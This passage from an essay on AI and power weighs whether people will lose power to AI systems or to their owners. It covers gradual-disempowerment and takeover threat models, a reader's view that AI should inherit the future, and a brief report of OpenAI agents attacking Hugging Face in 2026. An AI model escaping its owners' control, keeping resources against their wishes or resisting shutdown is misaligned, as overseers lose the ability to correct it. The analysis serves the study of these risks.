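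Companies have warned of disaster in public while resisting strict rules. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. TIME reported the following month that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken their AI law, arguing that the law should not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders challenged AI executives to stop funding political groups that campaign against candidates who favour serious safeguards (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

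But people who fear catastrophe have also made proposals that companies fought. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and would have allowed the state to sue them. Many AI safety researchers supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it.

Politicians who prefer self-regulation do not always believe the warnings either. After Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump said that the industry was exaggerating. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), House speaker Mike Johnson said that companies, not Congress, should police safety, because a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. Both men reached the result that Gebru fears out of concern about competition with China,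 without accepting that AI might kill everyone.

Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligent AI for longer than almost anyone. In Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026), Bourgon says there are good reasons to be cynical about the chief executives, but that they sincerely fear losing control. Their sincerity would not remove the problem of regulatory capture, because an executive who believes the technology is dangerous may be more convinced that only insiders understand it well enough to write the rules.

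### TESCREAL

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, examines the ideas behind the race for artificial general intelligence. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four movements hope that technology will transform human beings or carry them into space. Rationalism here means an online community devoted to better reasoning, and effective altruists try to find the most cost-effective ways to do good. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a moral priority today.

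Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funding and ideas, and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics. For instance, Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. They also argue that the same beliefs produce both the promise that AI will create a utopia and the warning that it will destroy humanity, and that both keep money flowing to the companies that build AI.

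A calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom shows why longtermism worries people who study present harms. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated that Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, would then be worth

10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

in expectation, which is a hundred million. On this reasoning a tiny and unverifiable reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh almost any harm to people alive today, including everything that happened to the victims of Robodebt or to Sama's labellers.

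People can worry about extinction without accepting any of this, simply because they don't want living people to die. If Hubinger's 10% were right, the expected number of deaths among the roughly eight billion people now alive would be 800 million. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at only 3%, and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. Even at 0.38%, the expected number of deaths would be about 30 million. All of these probabilities are educated guesses.

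The history that Gebru and Torres trace is relevant to who paid for early AI safety research and which questions researchers studied, but it cannot establish whether a particular warning is correct. Their acronym, TESCREAL, also groups together people who want to build superintelligence quickly and people who want governments to ban it.

Gebru and Torres's engineering argument is stronger than their genealogy. Engineers test a bridge or a medical device against a specification of what it must do and under what conditions. Nobody can write such a specification for a system meant to do everything, so nobody can test it properly. Gebru and Torres conclude that trying to build one is inherently unsafe. They recommend narrow systems with clear purposes, and many people who fear extinction would agree.

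### Two groups of researchers and a shared concern

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then searched them for 114 terms typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics. They used a language model to remove papers that had matched by accident, which left 6,442. Roytburg and Miller labelled a paper "pure" safety or ethics if all its matching terms came from one list, and "mixed" otherwise. They classified each researcher by combining the scores of that person's papers.

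Among researchers who wrote at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. If the network's 1,233 pure safety researchers and 1,003 pure ethics researchers had chosen partners at random, only about half of their collaborations would have been within a camp. The links between the camps were fragile, since 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of them.

Roytburg and Miller suggest that two complaints help keep AI ethics and safety researchers apart. Ethics researchers say that warnings of extinction distract from present harms, while safety researchers say that calls for justice are too vague for engineers to put into practice.

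The study's keyword sorting can separate people who study the same problem in different words, such as "transparency" and "interpretability". By the same method, 51% of the researchers with two or more papers counted as mixed, so the headline figure overstates how complete the division is. Nine of the twelve conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and the other three specialise in ethics, fairness or security. The study leaves out law reviews, economics journals and books, and therefore most of law and political economy. Its results describe a division among computer scientists and their close colleagues, and do not show how far Kapczynski or Acemoglu stands from the safety community. Co-authorship data also cannot show whether one camp takes attention from the other.

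Experts who rank AI risks do not divide them neatly into present and future. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists in late 2025 to assess 24 risks for the period up to 2030. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own.

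The experts ranked power centralisation among the five most severe risks, together with dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information. Even if governments and companies took practical precautions, the experts gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

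This study counts a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or the worldwide collapse of democracy as a "catastrophe", so the term includes events much less severe than extinction. The percentages are averages of personal judgments, and a different group of experts might give different ones. But the ranking makes it hard to treat concentrated power as a minor issue that only critics of the industry care about. Kulveit and colleagues also study wages, taxes and how responsive governments are, and research on those subjects would be useful to both camps.

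### Two assemblies in autumn 2026

Both camps held large public meetings within five weeks of each other.

| | Pro-Human Assembly | People's AI Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Date and place | 15 September 2026, Washington | 19 October 2026, New York |
| Organisers | Future of Life Institute | AI Now Institute and More Perfect Union, a pro-worker media organisation |
| Speakers | Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, with progressives and AI safety advocates | Zohran Mamdani, Lina Khan, Naomi Klein, Karen Hao and Arundhati Roy |
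| Demands | Human control of AI, a pause in advanced development, accountable companies | Limits on data centres, public control of AI, accountable companies |

Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes* that several hundred people came to the Washington meeting. The organisers had also attracted actors, religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Sanders warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He was about to introduce a bill with the same aims. Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, thought Congress would be too slow and wanted the president to act alone.

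By March 2026, the Future of Life Institute had taken up much of what its critics in 2023 accused it of neglecting. The 33 principles it published that month include avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable. The Verge lists AI Now's Meredith Whittaker, Bannon and the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten among the signatories.

In New York, Mayor Mamdani argued that the rapid spread of AI was not inevitable and backed a major expansion of the state's moratorium on data centres. AI Now has not accepted the argument that AI could cause human extinction. In November its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and recommended the established risk assessment methods that engineers use in other industries.

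The speakers came closest to agreeing about the companies' power. Bannon told the Washington audience that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Klein, in Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026), described opposition to AI as "a resistance to oligarch power". A week before the first meeting, Garrison Lovely had argued in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) that society can manage existential risks only by taking on the industry's concentrated power.

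Data centres are another point of agreement, since a town that refuses one protects its water and electricity and also makes it slightly harder to train a larger model. The Common Dreams essay tries to serve both aims by recommending a moratorium on facilities for training the largest models until their developers meet enforceable safety, environmental and labour standards. Hospitals and universities could still build ordinary computing centres.

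Amba Kak of AI Now had described the difficulty with such alliances after a broad coalition stopped Congress from barring state regulation of AI in 2025. In AI Now Institute's *Why the AI Moratorium’s Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*, Kak said it was easy to agree on what to oppose, and that "The harder question is: What is it that we do want?" The speakers in Washington disagreed on the answer. Sanders wanted to cooperate with China on a treaty, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips.

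## Whether people lose power to AI systems or to those who own them

Steve Bannon and Naomi Klein both described the struggle over AI as resistance to oligarchs. On that view, a small group of people will hold the power that everyone else loses. Kulveit and colleagues take seriously the possibility that the oligarchs will lose power too.

### Power, title and control

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two kinds of power. Power over people is the ability to make them do things they would not otherwise do. Power to achieve one's ends is the capacity to do many different things, such as finding food, forming friendships or starting a business. Power over someone is not always harmful. A basketball coach, for example, decides how the players train, but they agree to this and benefit from it.

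Bales then describes three forms of disempowerment:

- **Domination** occurs when somebody else holds illegitimate power over a person.
- **Incapacitation** occurs when people can no longer build decent daily lives.
- **Disenfranchisement** occurs when humans as a species no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation.

Domination always has a victim, but one party can gain power to achieve its ends without anyone else losing power. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer, for example, becomes richer while patients become healthier. Anyone arguing that AI systems will disempower people must therefore show both that the systems will be able to do a great deal and that they would control people or take resources people need.

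If one human dictator made every important decision, almost everyone would live under domination, but humanity would not be disenfranchised by Bales's definition, because a human would still be in charge. Critics of corporate power mostly fear something like this dictatorship, while Kulveit and colleagues also fear that no human would be in charge.

Bales writes about AI systems that actively seek power, though gradual disempowerment can happen without them. He doubts that very capable systems would try to control people. A system has reason to do so only while it needs human labour or human resistance could threaten it, and neither would be true of a system far stronger than people. Such a system could still take land and energy. If nobody needs human work, people are more likely to lose resources than to face forced labour.

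Legally owning something is also different from controlling it. Someone whose pension fund invests in thousands of companies owns a small part of each but chooses none of their products. Control of AI can itself be divided. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) separates the authority to act for someone from the practical ability to run an agent and shut it down. A hospital could have the authority while its software supplier had the practical ability.

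Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that people who hand over decisions to AI still have control if they keep the right to decide, can replace the system, and have institutions able to change the arrangement. By this test, a company's owners could let AI make every decision and remain in control if they could replace it and knew when they should.

### The case that owners gain the power

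Critics of corporate power usually start with ownership. *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None* (Cordelli 2026) summarises the view of radical republicans, a group of political philosophers who argue that ownership lets some people control the labour of others, because people without property must work for owners to survive. An owner who used AI instead of workers would have no labour to control, but people without property would still depend on owners for food and housing, and would have little to offer in exchange.

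The British think tank IPPR points out in *Owning the Future* that a growing share of income for capital would do little harm if everybody owned capital. But by its figures, the wealthiest tenth of British households owned 45% of the country's wealth and almost 70% of its financial wealth, while the poorer half owned 9% of the country's wealth. Much of what ordinary families own is housing, which gives them no say over what companies do.

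In *The Strange Death of the Liberal Individual* (2023), Varoufakis argues that the owners' power extends to people's desires. He says cloud capital breaks a person's identity into a record of clicks, which algorithms can manipulate for profit.

Tom Davidson, who has studied how small groups could use AI to seize power, reaches a similar conclusion from within the AI safety community. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, he accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that some will still own companies, land and computers. If AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to those owners, who can use AI to invest it. Davidson concludes that the versions of gradual disempowerment he finds convincing either concentrate power among humans or depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from the aims of the people it is supposed to serve.

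An example shows why he expects concentration. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to the owners of capital. The majority of the population earns 70% of the wages and owns 10% of the capital.

majority's income = 0.7 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 46

AI then takes over all paid work. If output stays at 100, capital earns all of it.

majority's income = 0.1 × 100 = 10

| Who receives income | Before automation | After automation, same output | After automation, ten times the output |
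|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 46 | 10 | 100 |
| Wealthy minority | 54 | 90 | 900 |
| AI systems | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI systems do all the work but receive no income. Output would have to grow 4.6-fold for the majority to be as well off as before. If it grew tenfold, the majority would be more than twice as rich but would still receive only a tenth of all income. This is what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, except that the lost share has gone to other people. A 40% tax on the minority's income would restore the majority's share, if the majority still had enough influence to get it passed.

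The economist Philip Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century* why owners have not already pulled this far ahead. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. As owners accumulate hammers, each one earns them less, while workers become more valuable because someone has to use the hammers. Robots that could use the hammers themselves would remove this limit. Capital could then keep earning as it accumulated, and its share of income would approach 100%.

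Trammell measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and apparently above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Trammell suggests that the coefficient for income could reach 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

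Equal returns are unlikely, because small investors often cannot buy into the fastest-growing companies before those companies go public. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Many people would also start with nothing to invest, since 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

### Owners who keep only the title

The income table does not show who decides how to spend the minority's 90. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, raised this problem in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they missed most of the new wealth. Kings once had absolute power and later became figureheads, and Duvenaud fears that humans could likewise become a "useless head of state" for a machine economy they do not understand.

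Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, gives the most detailed comparison with the aristocracy. Land was the main form of capital until factories and railways offered much higher returns. Landowners could in principle have bought shares in everything new, but most of the growth came from firms that did not yet exist, and many of those needed little outside money. Landowners also could not tell how much a factory would earn on a particular site, so they could not charge its owner the full value of the land.

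Some of the gains therefore went to newcomers, and even small losses to them add up. If newcomers captured 1% of the old owners' share in each round of growth, that share would halve after about 69 rounds, or after about seven if they captured 10%. Millidge adds that managers know more about a company than its shareholders do and pay closer attention to it, so they would hold much of the power even if the shareholders' stake never shrank.

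The newcomers of the nineteenth century, however, were people who could legally keep their profits. Trammell expects new fortunes to stop displacing old ones once entrepreneurs are themselves capital, which people can own and leave to their children. If an AI system founds a successful company, the system's owner gets the founder's share. Most of Millidge's mechanisms would then move wealth from some human owners to others, as they did in the Industrial Revolution. They would move it to AI only if AI systems could keep what they earned.

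The example of the monarchy has a different weakness, which is that it fits a violent AI takeover, or the threat of one, better than a gradual loss of control. In a reply to Davidson's notes, Kulveit mentions His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, whose predecessors go back to about the thirteenth century. Kings originally had a large say in which customs duties to collect and could spend the money. Today the authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he no longer decides what it collects or how the money is spent. Another reader objected that this change was far from peaceful. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later British kings gave up powers after seeing what happened to Louis XVI in France.

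The examples of kings and aristocrats show that people can keep formal title after losing the power that came with it. But the people who gained that power wanted it and organised to get it. Kulveit and colleagues need to explain how power could pass to AI systems even if those systems don't want it.

Some people would welcome a transfer of power to AI systems. A reader's reply to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares AI systems to children who deserve to inherit the future, and suggests that people who resist would be like aristocrats trying to stop the Industrial Revolution to protect their rank. Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to AI could be good, but only if the AI is well aligned. The comparison with children assumes that AI systems have interests that matter morally, whereas the descendants of the people who displaced the aristocracy plainly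 had such interests.

### When delegation becomes loss of control

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose power to AI systems through competition, because firms that keep close human oversight lose out to those that don't. Davidson replies that this gives owners a reason to stop checking AI's decisions, but not to let AI systems keep the proceeds. An owner could tell an obedient AI to make as much money as possible and then turn over the profits.

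Automation might even strengthen owners. Company law lets shareholders leave decisions to managers because nobody can write rules in advance for every event. According to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), owners could instead tell a machine to calculate the best decision continuously, which would reduce the separation between ownership and control. A human manager may want a larger office or a famous acquisition, but an AI that faithfully followed the shareholders' instructions would not have such personal aims. Millidge's argument about managers therefore depends on AI managers having aims of their own or measuring success badly.

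*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models how people could lose power to those who own AI systems. Human-owned firms let AI allocate their resources, and the AI values both the firms' income and a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for what the owners want. In one version, several software firms rely on the same outside provider, which is large enough to influence wages and the risks they share. Each firm keeps legal ownership, but the provider, which none of them owns, coordinates their decisions. The firms have lost control to other people if the provider obeys its own shareholders, and to AI only if those shareholders cannot correct the system either.

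In replying to Davidson, Kulveit also asks whom an institution's AI would obey. If the American government's AI systems served the government as an institution, its human leaders might approve decisions they could neither understand nor change. If the systems obeyed the president personally, the country would move from a republic towards a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asks why leaders would not notice the first outcome and change the systems' instructions, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal purpose of protecting its people.

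The answer depends partly on how much of a competitive disadvantage alignment creates. Another reply to Davidson is that developers might know how to build trustworthy AI but find it slower or less profitable. Competitors could then choose the less trustworthy version, and Davidson's condition that AI must be misaligned would be easy to meet even though the technical solution was known.

Owners also need a state that enforces their property rights. Workers who lose their savings can still earn a wage, but pensioners who lose their pensions may have nothing. If everyone lived on capital income, everyone would be in the pensioners' position. Duvenaud imagines that if land or energy later became scarce, other parts of society might regard a few people's use of an acre as criminally wasteful, because the same resources could run millions of virtual minds. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story"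 for why people would fail to keep even a small income from the machine economy.

Influence over culture could also weaken owners, because people with little money can change what rich people want. Kulveit points to anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that, in his view, influence right-wing discussion on Twitter and even what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answers that Musk has remained exceptionally productive, and that people would own the AI systems that produced culture. A third participant recalls that the French court read Voltaire, whose ideas threatened it, because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. AI could make it easy for every side to produce witty material. If material favouring human control were nearly as entertaining as the competing material, people might prefer it even if its supporters had only 1% of the resources.

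### Whether AI systems could own property

Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems might "effectively own themselves". The law does not currently allow this. When an AI agent causes harm, courts look for a person or company to hold responsible. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), there might be no such person or company if somebody set up an agent to act on its own behalf, or if an agent kept running after its owner died or lost contact with it.

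Legislators could give such an agent legal personality, the status that lets a company own property and sue. The law has granted and denied this status for many reasons. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) recounts that Roman law recognised only the free male citizen as a full legal subject and treated slaves as property. A Roman master could still let a slave run a business with money that legally remained the master's, so ownership and daily control were already separate.

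Few authorities want to extend legal personality to AI. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) reports that various bodies have recently considered and rejected company-style personality for AI, and that a 2021 survey of American court decisions found little support among judges for widening legal personality. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human.

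Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a compromise called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and a public register would link every action to a human owner. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that software helps to govern.

The main purpose of the proposed structure is to identify who is legally responsible for an AI agent and to give the agent itself a reason to obey the law. An AI that needs an A-corp's money and computing power to pursue its goals would avoid breaking the law if a court could take those resources away.

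An owner could take all the profits and close the company, but might let the AI spend part of the money as a kind of salary if the AI did better work when it could pursue some of its own goals. That could become the leak that Millidge describes. Suppose capital earns 10% a year, and its human owners pay AI systems 5% of this income. The owners spend half of what remains and reinvest the rest, while the AI systems reinvest everything. Starting from nothing, the AI systems would own half of all capital after about 50 years. The human owners might have little reason to complain, because they would by then be about ten times as rich as at the start.

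This result depends on AI systems being able to save. Davidson expects competition between easily copied systems to push their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on, which would leave them nothing to invest. His critics reply that some companies earn more than their costs and gain lasting advantages despite competition. Lawmakers could settle the matter more simply by barring AI systems from keeping anything.

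Arbel and colleagues answer the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by asking, "Compared to what?" They think that without A-corps, the gains may well go to the few companies that develop the technology. They add that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that people could vote to keep AI out of critical sectors. This reply holds only if votes are still effective, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Legal personality is therefore a possible route to disempowerment, but a country could prohibit it completely and still have companies whose human owners had lost control.

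### Whether a few owners could coordinate

If owners could see that they were losing control, they might agree to compete less. Davidson thinks this would be fairly easy because a small number of people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China, and aligned AI could warn them of the danger and help them negotiate. They would face an iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement once but loses when the other side retaliates in later rounds. Such agreements can last if everyone expects to keep dealing with one another.

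Agreements to cooperate are harder to sustain if the first side to break one gains a permanent lead, because the others can no longer retaliate. Davidson's critics add that rivals who agree that they should cooperate may still quarrel over how to divide the benefits. Some leaders might also accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. Each leader who did so would put pressure on the others to do the same.

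Davidson himself constructs a stronger version of the opposing case, in which about 20 leading AI companies compete across several countries and hundreds of executives and officials would have to agree. In this scenario, voters and customers prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells them their future is at risk. Two countries might ask their AI systems to check that each was keeping its promises, but neither would let a foreign system inspect its secret code. To stay competitive, owners have to use systems that divert more than 99% of the value to the systems' own purposes.

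He found this version more convincing than he had expected, but still estimates that the disempowerment of all humans after developers had solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a personal judgment, but the reasoning is sound in one respect, because anyone who predicts that everyone will lose control has to explain why the people with the most money, the best information and the strongest motive all fail to prevent it.

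Successful coordination would help owners much more than anyone else. If a dozen billionaires agreed to keep control of their AI systems, they would prevent disenfranchisement in Bales's sense, but the majority in the earlier example would still receive 10.

### The dispute over the starting point

Kulveit and colleagues begin from the claim that large societal systems are "fairly aligned" with human preferences. A writer in the technology magazine Logic instead describes capitalism as a way of organising society so that capital can grow. In this account, most people must sell their labour to buy what they need, and whether they get what they want is incidental. Many political economists would at least agree that today's markets respond more to purchasing power than to people.

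The argument depends less on its first claim than it seems to, because it is mainly about change. If institutions give people some consideration because they need their work, they could give them less once that need is gone, whether they started out generous or harsh. Similarly, a tenant with a bad landlord can still lose the little bargaining power that comes from paying rent. Someone who thinks companies already sacrifice people for profit should also readily accept that AI could follow bad incentives more effectively than people do.

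Davidson bases one of his objections on the premise that the economy, culture and the state start out good. If these systems can spread trouble to one another, he asks, why would they not also keep one another good? A critic who rejects the premise does not have to answer this question.

The argument depends on the premise that people now have some protection because institutions need them. The enslaved workers and colonial subjects discussed earlier are evidence that this protection can be very weak. Where it is weak, automation removes little protection, and the main danger is that a bad arrangement becomes permanent. The premise also affects what people should want to preserve. If present institutions mostly serve their owners, keeping humans in charge of them would protect those owners' power along with everyone else's.

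### How to tell the two outcomes apart

A falling labour share would not settle the dispute, because both sides predict it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also measuring the share of GDP attributable to AI as distinct from labour and ordinary capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. These measures would show how much people have delegated but not whether they could take back control, since an AI could make 95% of a company's decisions and still stop when its owner told it to.

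The most informative observation would be what happens when powerful owners try to change course at the expense of growth or profit.

| What to observe | If owners gain power | If AI systems gain power |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Falls | Falls |
| Profits of AI-run companies | Owners can withdraw and spend them | AI managers keep reinvesting them against the owners' wishes |
| Owners' orders to stop or change an AI system | Take effect at a bearable cost | Fail, or ruin the owners who give them |
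| Agreements among leading owners to limit delegation | Last | Collapse, although the owners want to keep them |

If the heads of the largest companies and governments jointly wanted to shut down a major AI-run operation and could not, that would be strong evidence against the view that people lose power to the owners of AI rather than to the systems themselves. A decision not to shut down an operation they could stop would be harder to interpret, because AI-produced culture might have shaped their choice.

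The cases in earlier sections fit the view that people lose power to those who own AI systems. Uber's managers chose its pricing formula, and Michigan's officials were able to switch off automatic fraud findings. But both used software far simpler than the systems in dispute. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 show that a company can lose control of particular systems, but not that competition prevents it from regaining control.

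### Concentration first, loss of control later

The two outcomes could also happen in sequence. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) describes a "capital singularity", in which investors find that they earn the most by pooling their money and giving a few human or AI agents as much freedom as possible to invest it. At first, wealth would become concentrated among human owners. Later, some of them might be unable to compete without letting AI make decisions, or unable to understand those decisions.

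*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that one party can lose control without another gaining it. If thousands of companies depend on the same few models, one fault could make them all lose control at once without making any rival stronger. The choice between AI systems and their owners is therefore too simple, because people could lose power without either gaining it.

Davidson accepts part of this sequence. He finds gradual disempowerment much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power while a few owners kept it, without a coup. This concentration might make the later loss of control less likely, because a small group can coordinate more easily, or more likely, because fewer people would be in a position to notice a mistake or refuse an order.

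The first stage has better support than the second. The first requires AI that can replace most workers and capital ownership about as unequal as today's. The second also requires that owners cannot correct or replace their systems. Most people would already depend on what others chose to give them in the first stage, but they might still be able to persuade, tax or outlive a human owner. They would lose those options in the second stage.

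## Proposed remedies and the leverage they depend on

People who saw their influence shrinking would probably try to stop it. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave this out. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI add up until society collapses. In his reading, the feedback loops in both scenarios only make the danger worse. Neither scenario includes a loop in which people respond to harm by pushing back.

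Jedlička describes five kinds of social process that could change the outcome. People act on their beliefs about a technology even when they are wrong, just as a false rumour can ruin a bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Whether AI caused a round of layoffs may therefore matter less than whether the public blames it. Shared beliefs can also lead people to organise. He imagines "AI-loyalists", including workers whose jobs depend on the industry, opposing a movement of people whom AI has displaced.

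Early decisions can be hard to reverse, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. AI will spread at different speeds in Europe, China and the United States because their institutions differ. Some people will grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will resist anything that seems to limit their freedom.

Jedlička thinks these processes could produce a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of transformative AI, possibly before the technology arrives. Predicting an AI takeover could then prevent one by mobilising people against it.

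He is right that Kulveit and colleagues describe little organised conflict, but they do argue that automated surveillance and policing could make protest ineffective. His historical examples don't refute this. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, faced thousands of soldiers and a new law that made machine-breaking punishable by death. Resistance has usually worked better when elites needed the people resisting as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. The Russian tsar fell in 1917 after troops in Petrograd refused to fire on crowds and joined them, but an automated army would have no soldiers for crowds to win over.

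Jedlička's best reply is that people who act on what they expect can resist while employers and governments still need them. Many of the workers at risk are also skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the weavers were. But he does not predict that they would win, and he warns that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades.

### Union contracts

After the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, the film and television studios agreed that AI output would not count as literary or source material, so a studio could not reduce a writer's pay or credit by having AI produce the first draft. Studios could not require writers to use AI, and had to tell writers if any material they gave them was AI-generated. The agreement left open whether studios could train AI on the writers' scripts.

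Later contracts went further in some respects. American video game performers ended a nearly year-long strike in 2025 with an agreement that requires companies to get their consent before making digital replicas of them. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike to stop companies from generating their voices while they are out. Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts stopped work for three days in 2024 and won a six-year contract that bans fully automated port equipment.

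These contracts protect the leverage that unions used to win them, but only until they expire. The union must then bargain again, perhaps with an employer that could by then manage without its members. A contract also binds only the companies that sign it, so a new studio could make films entirely with AI. Unions can use the time before a contract expires to demand pro-worker tools, which make their members' skills more valuable.

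### Collective bargaining over data

In June 2025, *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* proposed that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users pool their data and let trusted organisations negotiate with AI companies. The negotiations would cover payment, permitted uses and what the companies must disclose.

The case for bargaining together is that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Suppose the work of 10,000 photographers is worth $10 million to an AI developer, but each portfolio adds only $50 because the others contain similar pictures. Photographers who negotiate separately can get at most $500,000 in total. If they negotiate as a group and can withhold all their pictures, they can ask for up to $10 million.

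This works only if developers cannot take the same material from elsewhere, so the paper also recommends blocking unlicensed access. Sellers who jointly set their terms may look like an illegal cartel, so the paper proposes that competition authorities create a safe harbour, a rule confirming that such bargaining is lawful. The paper acknowledges that a labour cartel could become unhealthy for markets too.

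The largest payment so far came through a lawsuit. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, to settle a class action over pirated copies. But the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use, so authors whose books the company had bought had much less leverage.

Data could keep some value after human labour has lost most of its value. A medical system, for instance, would still need information about patients' bodies. But withholding new data does not remove what models have already learned. Models that improve by solving problems whose answers a computer can check also need fewer human examples.

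### Antitrust and the separation of layers

Competition authorities can break up a company or forbid it to operate at two levels of a market. In 1906, the US Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway could favour its own coal over coal from the mines that depended on it. A similar rule for AI might stop cloud companies from owning model developers, or stop developers from competing with businesses that build on their models.

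The Google search case is a recent test of American antitrust law. In September 2025, nearly five years after the Justice Department sued, Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He ordered the company to share some search data with competitors and banned exclusive distribution contracts, including those for its Gemini assistant. He was cautious partly because of the rise of AI chatbots.

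Breaking up AI companies relies on the state's power to enforce the law, so it could still be done after companies no longer needed workers. But a government that depended on a few of these companies for its revenue and its own administration might be reluctant to break them up. Due process rights have the same strength and weakness, because courts and officials must be willing to enforce them.

### Public ownership and public computing

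One Project, an organisation that promotes economic democracy, argues in *How to Make AI Serve the Public* that rules and licences are not enough, because industries learn to weaken them. American radio broadcasters, for example, had to serve the public in return for using the airwaves, but lobbying gradually made this duty meaningless. One Project wants the public to hold a controlling share of large AI companies through institutions independent of the current government. It thinks the most likely opportunity would be a crisis in which the companies needed a bailout.

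Owning shares does not guarantee control. In August 2025 the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in return for subsidies, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

One Project also cites Germany, where workers elect half the members of large companies' supervisory boards. German law applies this rule only to companies with more than 2,000 employees, and shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. A company that automated most of its jobs could fall below the threshold, so workers would lose their seats as well as their jobs. Shares held for the whole public would avoid this problem.

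Public computing gives researchers an alternative to company clouds and more freedom to choose their questions. New York's Empire AI consortium, for example, uses state and private money to build shared computing facilities for universities. But the consortium still has to buy chips from an industry dominated by a few companies, and its computers are far smaller than those of the leading AI companies.

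### Taxing labour and capital equally

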